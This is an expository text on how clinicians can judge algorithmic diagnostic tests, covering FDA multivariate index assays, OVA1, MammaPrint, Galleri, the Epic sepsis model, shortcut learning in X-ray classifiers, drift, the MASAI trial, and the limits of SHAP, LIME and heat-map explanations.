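The doctor's second result, the classifier's "high risk", did not come from an analyser, so she has no laboratory to call about it. But laboratories have long reported results partly produced by an algorithm. They measure several substances in the ordinary way, then use a formula to combine the measurements into a single score. Regulators had to decide what to require of such tests well before hospitals installed deep learning.

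### Laboratory tests with a formula inside

In September 2006 the FDA announced draft guidance on what it called in vitro diagnostic multivariate index assays. FDA (2006) described them as tests that use an algorithm to turn data, at least partly from laboratory assays, into a result for diagnosing or treating disease. Read literally, that description would cover even the routine estimate of kidney function from creatinine, age and sex. The revised draft, FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Multivariate Index Assays* (2007), narrowed the definition by adding a condition about what the user can verify. Under it, a multivariate index assay combines several variables into one patient-specific result whose derivation is "non-transparent and cannot be independently derived or verified by the ...".

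So the FDA based its definition on what clinicians can do for themselves. It excluded the kidney estimate and the Framingham score, a published formula for the risk of heart disease, because clinicians can interpret both from general medical knowledge. It included gene profiles for breast cancer and scores built from several immunoassays, because clinicians need information from the developer to interpret the results. The exclusion of the triple test in pregnancy, which combines three blood markers, is harder to justify. The FDA left it out because clinicians had long experience of using it, though few of them could work out its result by hand.

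The FDA worried that patients were making critical decisions based on results that neither their doctors nor the agency had validated. Its remedy was to have developers show how accurately the whole system performed in the intended patients, from taking the sample to reporting the score. The requirements would also be stricter for higher-risk uses. A test that estimates the risk of a cancer coming back might need only 510(k) clearance, but the same test might need full approval if doctors used it to choose who gets chemotherapy.

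The FDA never finalised the draft. It turned instead to a broader rule covering every test that a laboratory develops for its own use, which it issued in May 2024 and a federal court in Texas struck down in March 2025. An American laboratory can therefore still offer its own multivariate index assay without FDA review, although some companies have sought clearance anyway. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Requirements for the Development and Use of In-House In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices* (2025) repeats the draft's two-part definition almost word for word, and obliges laboratories to validate the algorithm as rigorously as the chemistry.

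### An ovarian score and a breast-cancer signature

The woman with bloating might later be given OVA1, a test the FDA cleared in 2009. It measures CA-125 and four other blood proteins, and its software combines them into a score from 0 to 10. For a woman past the menopause, a score of 4.4 or more originally meant a high risk of cancer. The formula has only five inputs and need not be complex, but it is proprietary, so a doctor who could see all five protein levels still could not work out the score.

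The score is meant to help decide whether a cancer specialist should operate on a woman who already has an ovarian mass and is going to have surgery. Bristow and colleagues tested it in 2013 on 494 such women, 92 of whom had cancer. They counted a woman as positive if either the score or her doctor's own impression pointed to cancer. That caught 88 of the 92 cancers but also flagged 198 of the 402 women without cancer, so a positive result had a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, no better than CA-125 by itself. A negative result was far more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.09, and lowered the probability of cancer from 19% to 2%. A doctor can use these figures without knowing the formula if her patient resembles the women in the study, but the 61-year-old does not, because she has not yet had a scan.

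MammaPrint measures the activity of 70 genes in a breast tumour and classifies patients as being at low or high risk of the cancer spreading. Researchers in Amsterdam chose the genes because their activity was correlated with relapse in earlier patients. A large randomised trial, MINDACT, later evaluated the test. Among women whose tumours were high-risk by the usual clinical criteria but had a low-risk gene profile, about 95% of those who went without chemotherapy were alive and free of distant spread after five years. With chemotherapy, the figure was about 1.5 percentage points higher. Many women would accept that difference to avoid the treatment.

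A list of 70 genes may suggest how a test works, but even if many of them belong to a process such as wound healing, we can't safely infer that wound healing drives the disease. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested that inference in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. They found that three gene sets unrelated to cancer all predicted survival in data on 295 breast-cancer patients. One set reflected the effect of laughing after a meal, another the part of the body a skin cell came from, and the third social defeat in mice.

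They then compared each of 47 published breast-cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the 47 were not significantly better than the random sets at predicting survival, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of the random sets with over 100 genes were significant predictors of survival.

Cell division accounts for most of this. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and Venet and colleagues found that the activity of 58% of the genes they measured rose or fell with a marker of cell division. A random set of 100 genes will therefore contain about 58 related to how fast the tumour is growing, and combining them gives a usable measure of its growth. After the data were adjusted for cell division, the published signatures lost most of their predictive power. Venet and colleagues compare the mistake to noticing that countries with more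 television sets have longer life expectancy and concluding that television is good for health.

Other researchers have disputed these findings. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated signatures had only a modest effect and that Venet's team tested them on a single group of patients, whereas a signature with a real biological basis should hold up in several. That objection is fair for the laughter and mouse signatures, but the team repeated the main comparison in a second group, where at most about three in ten published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* reports that published signatures outperform most random ones under a different statistical test. The dispute is about how many signatures carry specific biological information, and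 neither paper shows that prediction alone establishes a mechanism.

Venet and colleagues add that their result doesn't affect whether a signature is useful in the clinic, since a marker can be accurate without revealing how the disease progresses. *Grand Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Molecular Medicine* (Emmert-Streib, 2021) therefore classes breast-cancer signatures as black-box models, even though anyone can read the list of genes. *Beyond XAI* (Modhukur, Patel and Lingasamy, 2026) proposes that the evidence should match the claim, so researchers need to show that a gene predicts outcomes in new patients before calling it a prognostic marker, and that interfering with it changes the disease before calling it a drug target. The first kind of evidence matters more to a doctor deciding about chemotherapy, and a biological story about the 70 genes could make her more confident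 without making the test more accurate.

### One blood test for many cancers

Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL, relies more heavily on a classifier. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. These fragments carry small chemical tags, called methyl groups, whose pattern differs between tissues and between healthy and cancerous cells. The laboratory sequences fragments from about 100,000 regions of the genome and records which positions carry a tag. A classifier then determines whether the pattern contains a cancer signal and, if so, predicts which organ it comes from. The doctor receives the result and the likely organ, but no explanation of which fragments led to the result.

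In a 2021 study by Klein and colleagues, the test had a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 51.5%. A positive result therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 100, which would raise a 1% chance of cancer to about 50%. No tumour marker discussed so far has a ratio close to that. However, sensitivity was only 17% for stage I cancers, the ones most important to find by screening, and the people with cancer in the study already had a diagnosis.

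These figures describe clinical validity. Clinical utility has now been tested in a randomised trial, NHS-Galleri, whose full results were presented on 30 May 2026. According to LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026), the trial enrolled 142,250 people in England aged 50 to 77 without symptoms. (The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives 142,942.) Everyone had the usual screening, and half also had three annual Galleri blood tests. The investigators mainly wanted to know whether Galleri would reduce the number of people diagnosed at stage III or IV with any of 12 cancers. It did not. The rate with Galleri was 1.03 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14).

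CLP, a laboratory trade magazine, reports that stage IV diagnoses taken separately fell by 22% in the second round of screening and 26% in the third. In the University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers*, one of the investigators calls this reduction clinically meaningful because stage IV cancers have a much worse outlook. If stage IV diagnoses fell in those rounds while the combined total for stages III and IV stayed level, either stage III diagnoses or first-round stage IV diagnoses must have risen. A shift from stage IV to stage III could well help patients. But the fall in stage IV was a secondary result in a trial that missed its main goal, and none of these figures measures deaths. UKCTOCS, the CA-125 screening trial, also found cancers earlier but did not save lives.

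Only a comparison of people who had the test with people who did not can show whether the test does people good. Clinicians would still need that comparison even if every positive result came with a printout of the DNA fragments behind it.

### Repeating the measurement

Purely computational classifiers can go through the same sequence of checks as an assay, though each check needs some adaptation.

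| Laboratory check | Counterpart for a classifier |
|---|---|
| Measuring one sample many times | Running the classifier on repeat samples or images from one patient |
| Measuring accuracy in the patients who will have the test | External validation, in hospitals that did not supply the training data |
| Listing known interferences | Searching for shortcuts |
| Running daily control samples | Monitoring for drift |
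| Validating again after a change of reagent | Keeping track of versions and testing each one |

Classifiers can give very repeatable results. In *Robustness of steroidomics-based machine learning for diagnosis of primary aldosteronism*, Eisenhofer, Peitzsch and colleagues (2025) examined a classifier for a condition in which the adrenal glands make too much of the hormone aldosterone, raising blood pressure. The classifier uses the levels of several steroids in the blood to calculate a probability of disease. On repeated measurements of pooled control plasma, the imprecision of that probability averaged 2.5%, compared with 12.0% for the steroids used to calculate it. The researchers also took blood from 77 patients on three different days. Within a patient, aldosterone varied by 38% and its ratio to renin, the usual screening test, by 46%, while the classifier's score varied by 7%. Two laboratories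 that analysed 47 of the same samples also got closely matching scores.

A score can be steadier than the measurements it combines because their random errors partly cancel out. The shape of the formula may also contribute. Many classifiers convert a total *s* into a probability using a curve that is flat at both ends, like the one in the first section. Raising *s* from 4 to 5 increases the probability from 98% to 99%, while raising it from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 50% to 73%. So scores may look very stable in patients who are clearly ill or clearly well, but less stable in the uncertain cases where doctors most want help.

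Good repeatability does not make a classifier accurate, just as it did not make Rufer's hCG test accurate. A classifier that relies on the wrong feature of an X-ray will still give the same result each time it analyzes that X-ray.

### Accuracy in another hospital

Developers usually test a classifier on cases they held back from training. Those cases come from the same hospitals as the training cases, with the same scanners and recording habits, so they show little about how well the classifier will work elsewhere. External validation tests it on patients from other hospitals.

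The sepsis model built by Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, shows how much this can matter. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Epic had reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

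Wong and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63. At a score threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the alerts, 12% would have been right. The model's sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83% give an alert a likelihood ratio of 1.9, about the same as that of a raised CA-125 for early ovarian cancer. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and later released a version that hospitals can train on their own patients.

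Some of the difference comes from when the predictions are made. Another Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), studied about 77,000 hospital stays in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The Epic model's AUC was 0.87 using predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 using only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Using only those made before a blood culture was ordered, it was 0.53, barely better than chance. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection, so the model seems to have done best once staff were already suspicious. An alert that late adds little to what they know.

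These researchers didn't need to know how the model worked internally. They needed its scores, the patients' outcomes and the timing of events. But secrecy delayed the check, because the hospitals that bought the model had no independent study to consult.

### Interferences that nobody listed

Chemists can list most of what interferes with an immunoassay, such as biotin and heterophilic antibodies, because they know how the assay works. A classifier can learn from any feature that correlated with the disease in its training cases, so the list of possible interferences has no obvious end. Computer scientists call these misleading features shortcuts.

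Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks to recognise the infection on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind and tested them. The AUC was above 0.99 on X-rays from the same sources as the training images, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on X-rays from other hospitals. As Abgrall and colleagues recount, the networks were relying partly on how the patient was positioned and on laterality markers, the letters that radiographers place beside the body to show left and right.

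The style of a letter on an X-ray can predict COVID-19 because of how researchers collected the images. The COVID-19 X-rays often came from different hospitals than the other X-rays. Suppose one style of "R" appears on 95% of the infected patients' images and only 5% of the others. That style then has a likelihood ratio of 19, higher than that of most real signs of pneumonia. In a hospital that uses the same "R" on every X-ray, the ratio is 1, so the letter has no diagnostic value. DeGrave and colleagues identified the letters with heat maps and similar methods, but the drop in AUC had already shown that something was wrong.

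In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020) built a model to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They didn't want anyone to have to choose the variables, so they fed it every chart entry, laboratory result and fluid measurement from more than 21,000 stays, a total of 31,913 possible inputs. After 48 hours of data, the model's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.76 and 0.72 for two standard severity scores. But the entries that strongly predicted death included instructions about resuscitation, the assignment of consent to a next of kin, and a visit from a priest.

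Abgrall and colleagues worry that the model would go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed. Even if it never changes, someone usually calls the priest because the staff or the family expect the patient to die, so part of the prediction is the staff's own judgement in numerical form. The prediction may still be quite accurate, and would hold in other hospitals with similar customs. External validation would therefore not expose this problem, although it did expose the one with the letters on the X-rays.

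The model ranks its inputs by importance each hour, and Deasy and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use the ranking to disregard such entries. Their own example shows the limits of this approach. For a man of over 90 who died of heart failure, the model's estimated chance of death rose from 19% after one hour to 84% after twelve. In the thirteenth hour, when there were few new readings, the top-ranked entries included "no known drug allergies", and Deasy and colleagues say it is unclear why. A more dependable fix would be to remove the entries for resuscitation orders and the priest before training, and see how much of the 0.85 remains.

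### Drift and new versions

A laboratory runs control samples every day because reagents age and instruments wear. A classifier with fixed weights does not deteriorate this way, so if a hospital ran the same 100 old cases through the software each morning, it would get the same 100 answers for years. This check would catch a corrupted installation, but it would miss the more common problem of drift, a change in the patients or in how staff record them.

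In the spring of 2020, a change in patients severely affected the Epic sepsis model, although nobody had altered the model itself. COVID-19 causes fever, fast breathing and other signs that resemble those of sepsis. A study of 24 American hospitals found that daily alerts rose by 43% when the pandemic arrived, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off.

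To detect drift, a hospital has to compare the predictions with what happened to current patients. Suppose a classifier gave an average risk of 10% to 1,000 patients last quarter. If it is still calibrated, about 100 of them should have the disease, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. A count of 60 would be more than four standard deviations too low, so someone should find out why, just as laboratory staff would with a control reading that far off. This check can be much slower than running a control sample, which produces a result within the hour, because a missed cancer may take a year or more to become apparent. If doctors act on the predictions, they also change the outcomes. A model that prompts early antibiotics may appear to overestimate the risk of death because the antibiotics worked.

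A faster but cruder method is to watch the inputs and the alert rate. If 9% of patients triggered an alert last month and 21% do this month, the hospital can start investigating before outcomes are known.

Suppliers also change the software, so the same name may cover several sets of weights, and because of training opacity each set needs its own evidence of accuracy. Laboratories have a procedure for such changes. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care requires them to monitor an in-house test against its documented performance and to add every change of method, with the new validation, to a signed summary. They must also record false negatives that fall within the test's known error rate, since a cluster may point to a fault. These requirements cover laboratories, but a hospital that runs a classifier on its patient records could copy them if the supplier announced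 each new version and held it back until someone had tested it.

### Strong evidence without reasons

A Swedish trial of breast screening called MASAI shows what accuracy evidence can establish. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that arrangement or to one that used a commercial neural network. The network scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, but didn't explain why it marked them.

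In results from 2025, screening with the network found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The share of women recalled for a false alarm was almost the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. However, some of the extra cancers might have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, so finding them would be no benefit.

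The trial's report on interval cancers, published in the *Lancet* in January 2026, bears on that doubt. Interval cancers are found between screenings, usually because the woman notices a lump, and they tend to be more aggressive. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the group with the network and 1.76 in the group without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that the new arrangement was not worse by more than the margin set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the network and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

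No one had to explain the network's scores to obtain this evidence, which is better than the evidence for many laboratory tests in daily use. It is limited to Swedish women, one manufacturer's software, and an arrangement in which a radiologist still looks at every image. The trial has not shown fewer deaths. But a clinic that works in the same way has good grounds for using the network, and explaining its reasoning would add little to them.

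### Where the comparison with laboratory tests fails

A doctor can interpret a well-validated classifier's output much as she interprets an assay result. She uses a likelihood ratio or a calibrated probability from a study of patients like hers, knowing that it applies only to the version studied. But when a single result looks odd, she has fewer options than she would with an assay.

A clinician who doubts a CA-125 of 90 can have another laboratory measure the same protein with different antibodies. She cannot check a classifier's "high risk" result this way, because it does not refer to a particular substance in the woman's blood. Another company's classifier might use other inputs, predict a different outcome or set a different cut-off, so disagreement between the two would be hard to interpret. Agreement might not mean much either. If both companies trained on similar records, both models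 may have learned the same shortcut, just as 40 hCG tests all reacted to the same antibodies. The steroid classifier is an intermediate case, because a second laboratory can at least measure its inputs again. The clinician can still look for a different kind of evidence, such as an ultrasound scan, which is as good a check on the classifier as on the blood test.

The other difference is that a doctor's suspicions may well affect a classifier's output, whereas they do not affect the concentration of CA-125. The symptoms she records, the tests she orders and the referrals she writes can all be inputs to the classifier. When they are, she has to work out how much of the output adds to what she already knew.

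### Counting the same symptoms twice

Suppose a new version of the classifier reports a probability instead of "high risk", and gives the woman 14%. It is well calibrated. The doctor thinks about the two months of bloating, which she reckons is three times as common in women with ovarian cancer as in women without it. She therefore multiplies the odds by 3:

0.14 / 0.86 = 0.163, then 0.163 × 3 = 0.488, and 0.488 / 1.488 = 33%

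If the classifier did not use the bloating, and the bloating adds information that its other inputs lack, 33% is a reasonable estimate. If the classifier did use it, the 14% already includes it. Dividing the odds by 3 removes its effect and gives 0.163 / 3 = 0.054, or a probability of about 5%. The classifier used the bloating to raise the estimate from 5% to 14%, and the doctor then used it again to raise the estimate to 33%. If she would recommend an operation at 25%, counting the bloating twice has led her to recommend one.

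A doctor can also make the opposite mistake. If she assumes that the software has taken everything into account, she will stay at 14% when she should be at 33%. She can't tell which situation she is in from the number, the classifier's AUC or its calibration across all patients. She needs the list of inputs, just as she did to combine the classifier with the CA-125 result, and the supplier can write it once for all patients. Abgrall and colleagues include a model's key variables and their medical relevance among the things clinicians should know before using it.

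A list of inputs is less helpful when it has 31,913 entries. The doctor could start by assuming that the model used whatever was in the record when it ran. What the patient has just told her, or a swelling she has just felt, is then new information, while last week's note about bloating is not. For an image classifier, the list may contain only "chest X-ray", which doesn't show whether the model relies on the letter in the corner, so external validation has to address that problem.

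An entry on the list also doesn't show how much weight the symptom received. Bloating might be on the list but barely affect the score, perhaps because doctors in the training hospitals rarely recorded it. The supplier can test for this without examining the model's internal workings, by checking what share of past patients with bloating and a score of about 14% had cancer. If the share was about 14%, the doctor should leave the score unchanged, but if it was 33%, she was right to adjust it.

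## Reading feature scores and heat maps

Some suppliers go beyond listing the inputs and add a second program that gives a reason for each output. Because this program runs after the classifier has finished, computer scientists call its result a post hoc explanation. For an X-ray or a tissue slide, the explanation is usually a heat map, a layer of colour over the image. For a prediction from a patient's record, it is usually a score for each feature, so the doctor might see "CA-125 +30, age +20" below her patient's result. How she can use those numbers depends on how the program calculated them.

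### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Feature scores are often SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction in a reference group.

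Suppose a classifier uses only a tumour marker and the patient's age. With neither input known, the predicted risk is the group's average, 10%. With the marker alone it is 30%, with age alone 20%, and with both 60%. The prediction has risen by 50 points, but how much each input contributed depends on which one the program reveals first:

| Order | Marker adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, then age | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 30 points (30% to 60%) |
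| Age, then marker | 40 points (20% to 60%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

SHAP averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added, so the marker gets 30 points and age gets 20, which together make up the rise from 10% to 60%. On its own, the marker adds 20 points and age adds 10. The other 20 points come from the combination, and SHAP splits them equally between the two.

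The general formula for feature *i* in a model with *n* features is:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is a set of features that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*S*) is the program's prediction when given only those features. The sum runs over every such set. The right-hand bracket is how much adding *i* to the set changes the prediction, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, that share is ½ for both the empty set and the set containing the other feature, so the marker's score is ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30.

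Most classifiers cannot run with an input missing, so the program fills in values from the reference group. To get the prediction for "marker alone", it keeps the woman's own marker level, gives her the age of each reference patient in turn, and averages the results. This usually treats the inputs as independent, which Lundberg and Lee describe as an optional simplification. It can produce combinations that rarely occur, such as a 61-year-old in early pregnancy, and the classifier's output for them affects the score. Each added feature also doubles the number of feature sets. With 20 features there are over a million sets, so the program usually samples some of them and the scores are estimates.

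Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. That is a good argument for using Shapley values to divide a prediction among its features, but a clinician may not need to know how to divide it.

### Another reference group, another main reason

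A simple classifier would produce the numbers in the example. It predicts 60% for any woman who is over 50 and has a raised marker, and 0% for everyone else. In the reference group, half the women are over 50 and a third have a raised marker, independently of age. The average prediction is then ½ × ⅓ × 60% = 10%. Among women with a raised marker, the average is 30%, because half of them are over 50. Among women over 50, it is 20%, because a third of them have a raised marker.

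If the supplier instead takes its reference group from a gynaecology clinic, where two thirds of the women have a raised marker, the average prediction becomes 20% and the prediction from age alone becomes 40%. Depending on which factor is counted first, the marker now adds 10 or 20 points and age adds 30 or 20.

| Women in the reference group with a raised marker | Average prediction | Marker | Age | This woman's prediction |
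|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 10% | +30 | +20 | 60% |
| Two thirds | 20% | +15 | +25 | 60% |

The classifier, the patient and the 60% are unchanged, but age has replaced the marker as the main reason. Both lists are correct. One compares the woman with the first group and the other compares her with the clinic's patients, so a doctor who doesn't know which group the supplier chose cannot tell what the scores mean.

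### What follows from a score of +30

In this classifier, a normal marker would lower the prediction from 60% to 0%, a fall of 60 points, although the marker's score is "+30". If the limit is 35, a fall in the woman's level from 90 to 50 would not change the prediction. The score therefore doesn't measure how much the prediction would change if the marker changed, so subtracting a symptom's score from the prediction would not correct the double counting described earlier.

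A change in the classifier's prediction is different from a change in the woman's risk. If a drug removed CA-125 from her blood without affecting the tumour, the classifier would predict a lower risk, but she would be just as ill.

The scores also don't measure accuracy. They add up to 60% whether 60% of such women have cancer or only 6% do, so a badly calibrated classifier produces an equally tidy list.

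Researchers often mistake a high score for evidence of a cause. Modhukur and colleagues discuss a study of ovarian cancer in which SHAP identified the gene NR5A1 as important for predicting the response to platinum chemotherapy. The study's title called the gene a "candidate biomarker and druggable target". The laboratory support came from ten tumours, four of which had responded to treatment. The researchers tested 18 genes in those tumours without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 5%, about one of the 18 would pass by chance. Modhukur and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports calling NR5A1 only a "model-important feature".

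### When the score gives the wrong direction

Feature scores are a poor guide to what would happen if an input changed. Suppose a classifier's only input is the marker, its average prediction is 10%, and its prediction at a marker level of 90 is 60%. SHAP then has to attribute the whole difference, +50 percentage points, to the marker. The score would be the same whether the prediction was still rising at 90 or had peaked at 80 and was falling.

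Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this for every method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline. Linear means that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real case. If the type of model is flexible enough to follow a bent line, as almost any neural network is, there are always two models that give a feature the same score but behave in opposite ways near the patient.

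The theorem treats the score as a diagnostic test of the model, for instance a test of whether raising the marker would lower the prediction. The test's sensitivity and specificity, each taken for the model where it is lowest, add up to at most 1. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1 or less, which is no better than tossing a coin.

A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 test cases, and moved one feature at a time up and down by a tenth of its range to check whether its score predicted which direction would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tables of data, some cruder methods did better, including the plain gradient (the model's sensitivity to a tiny change in an input). On images, every method performed close to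 chance.

A Shapley value close to zero does not show that a feature has no effect, because a feature can matter a great deal while its effects relative to the baseline average to zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials which concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The values do not support that conclusion.

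Hatherley and colleagues defend the scores, arguing that an approximation can still be useful. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changes in its inputs. This result is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee that covers all flexible models but still allows people to learn something about some of them. But a doctor can't tell from the scores whether her model is one of these.

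Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To see how the classifier responds to a marker level of 70, users can enter 70 and run it again. This requires no theory of fair division and takes a few seconds if the supplier allows it.

### Features that rise and fall together

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Modhukur and colleagues also prefer scores for whole groups of genes when the genes are active together.

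*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, concludes that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one can largely stand in for another. Suppose two blood proteins rise and fall together. A supplier trains the classifier twice, with equal accuracy, and the first version relies mainly on protein A and the second on protein B. A faithful ranking has to change between versions, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about at least one of them. The solution is to give up completeness and report the two proteins as tied.

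A screen may therefore list protein A, rather than protein B, as the main reason for a result only because of the order of the training cases. If so, a doctor who looks for an explanation of a high protein A and ignores protein B is relying on a chance effect of training.

Modhukur and colleagues propose a scale from E0 to E4 for how well researchers have tested an explanation. E0 is a score with no checks. E1 requires researchers to state the method and the baseline, and E2 requires them to show that the scores stay stable when the data vary. For E3, they must test faithfulness, examine correlated features and report disagreement with other methods. E4 requires the same pattern of scores in an independent dataset. The NR5A1 study reached E1. Nobody has yet validated the scale, but it shows which checks a list of scores may lack.

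### LIME fits a simple model around one patient

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is older than SHAP and starts from a different idea. A complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case, so LIME builds a simple model that imitates it there:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with some features switched off. For an image, it switches off patches of neighbouring pixels by painting them black or filling them with an average colour.
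2. It runs the classifier on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It fits a short weighted sum to the results, with a penalty for complexity. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

For the two-input classifier, switching off an input might mean substituting a normal marker or an age under 50. The classifier gives 60% when both inputs are on and 0% for the other three combinations. If LIME weights all four combinations equally, the best-fitting sum assigns 30 percentage points each to the marker and age. If LIME halves a combination's weight for each input switched off, the marker and age get 40 points each.

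The simple model also imitates the classifier imperfectly. For the woman herself, it predicts 45% with equal weights and 53% with the other weights, while the classifier predicted 60%. No sum can express the rule "only if both are present", whatever weights LIME uses.

Lundberg and Lee found that one weighting makes LIME's calculation return Shapley values, so SHAP and LIME are more closely related than they look. LIME's usual weights come from rules of thumb. A developer can change them, and the doctor who reads the explanation would not know.

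### When two explanations disagree

The marker has now scored 30, 15 and 40 points for the same woman and the same 60%, making it more important than age, then less important, then equally important. Data scientists often run into this problem. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

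The data scientists cared less about the exact scores than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also appear in the same position. If one method lists CA-125, age and ultrasound, and another lists age, CA-125 and platelets, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is zero.

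The researchers applied such measures to six methods, eight models and four datasets, and found that disagreement was common for every kind of model and data. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The study did not include clinicians, but they are unlikely to do better than data scientists who use these tools in their work.

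Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations to make misleading ones less likely. This helps if the methods have different sources of error. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can both mislead because of how a model behaves on baseline inputs far from the patient's values, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Rufer's forty hCG results also agreed with each other because they shared a source of error.

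### How a heat map gets its colours

For an image, a list of scores for every pixel would be too long to be useful, so programs show the scores as colours. The simplest heat map shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These maps tend to look speckled. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, produces smoother maps by using patterns that the network has already extracted.

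An image network's last convolutional layer (the final stage that still keeps track of position) holds a stack of small grids, each showing how strongly some pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM calculates how sensitive the score for a diagnosis, *y*, is to the values in each grid *A*ₖ, and takes the average to get a weight for that grid, *α*ₖ. Then it adds the grids up and discards negative totals:

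*α*ₖ = average of ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ over all positions, and then heat map = max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ)

Suppose one grid responds to haziness and has a weight of 2, and another responds to straight edges and has a weight of −0.5. At a position where their values are 0.9 and 0.4, the total is 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.6, and the program paints that part of the image red. Where the values are 0.1 and 0.8, the total is −0.2, so the program sets it to 0 and leaves that part uncoloured.

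The grids behind these heat maps are coarse. On a chest X-ray, a grid may have only 14 squares in each direction, which the program stretches over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. If the X-ray covers an area 40 centimetres wide, each square is nearly 3 centimetres wide, about the size of a large lung nodule.

Even a sharp heat map would show only which parts of the image influenced the output. A red patch beside a collapsed lung may reflect the collapse or the drain a doctor has already inserted to treat it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, complains that such maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking".

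### Scrambling the network

A laboratory could test a CA-125 assay by leaving out the antibodies. If the analyser still reported 90, the result could not depend on CA-125. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, redrawing the map each time. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a faithful map should change completely.

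Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers destroyed parts of the network. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same however much of it was destroyed. Integrated Gradients was in between, because the direction of its scores soon bore no relation to the original, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph.

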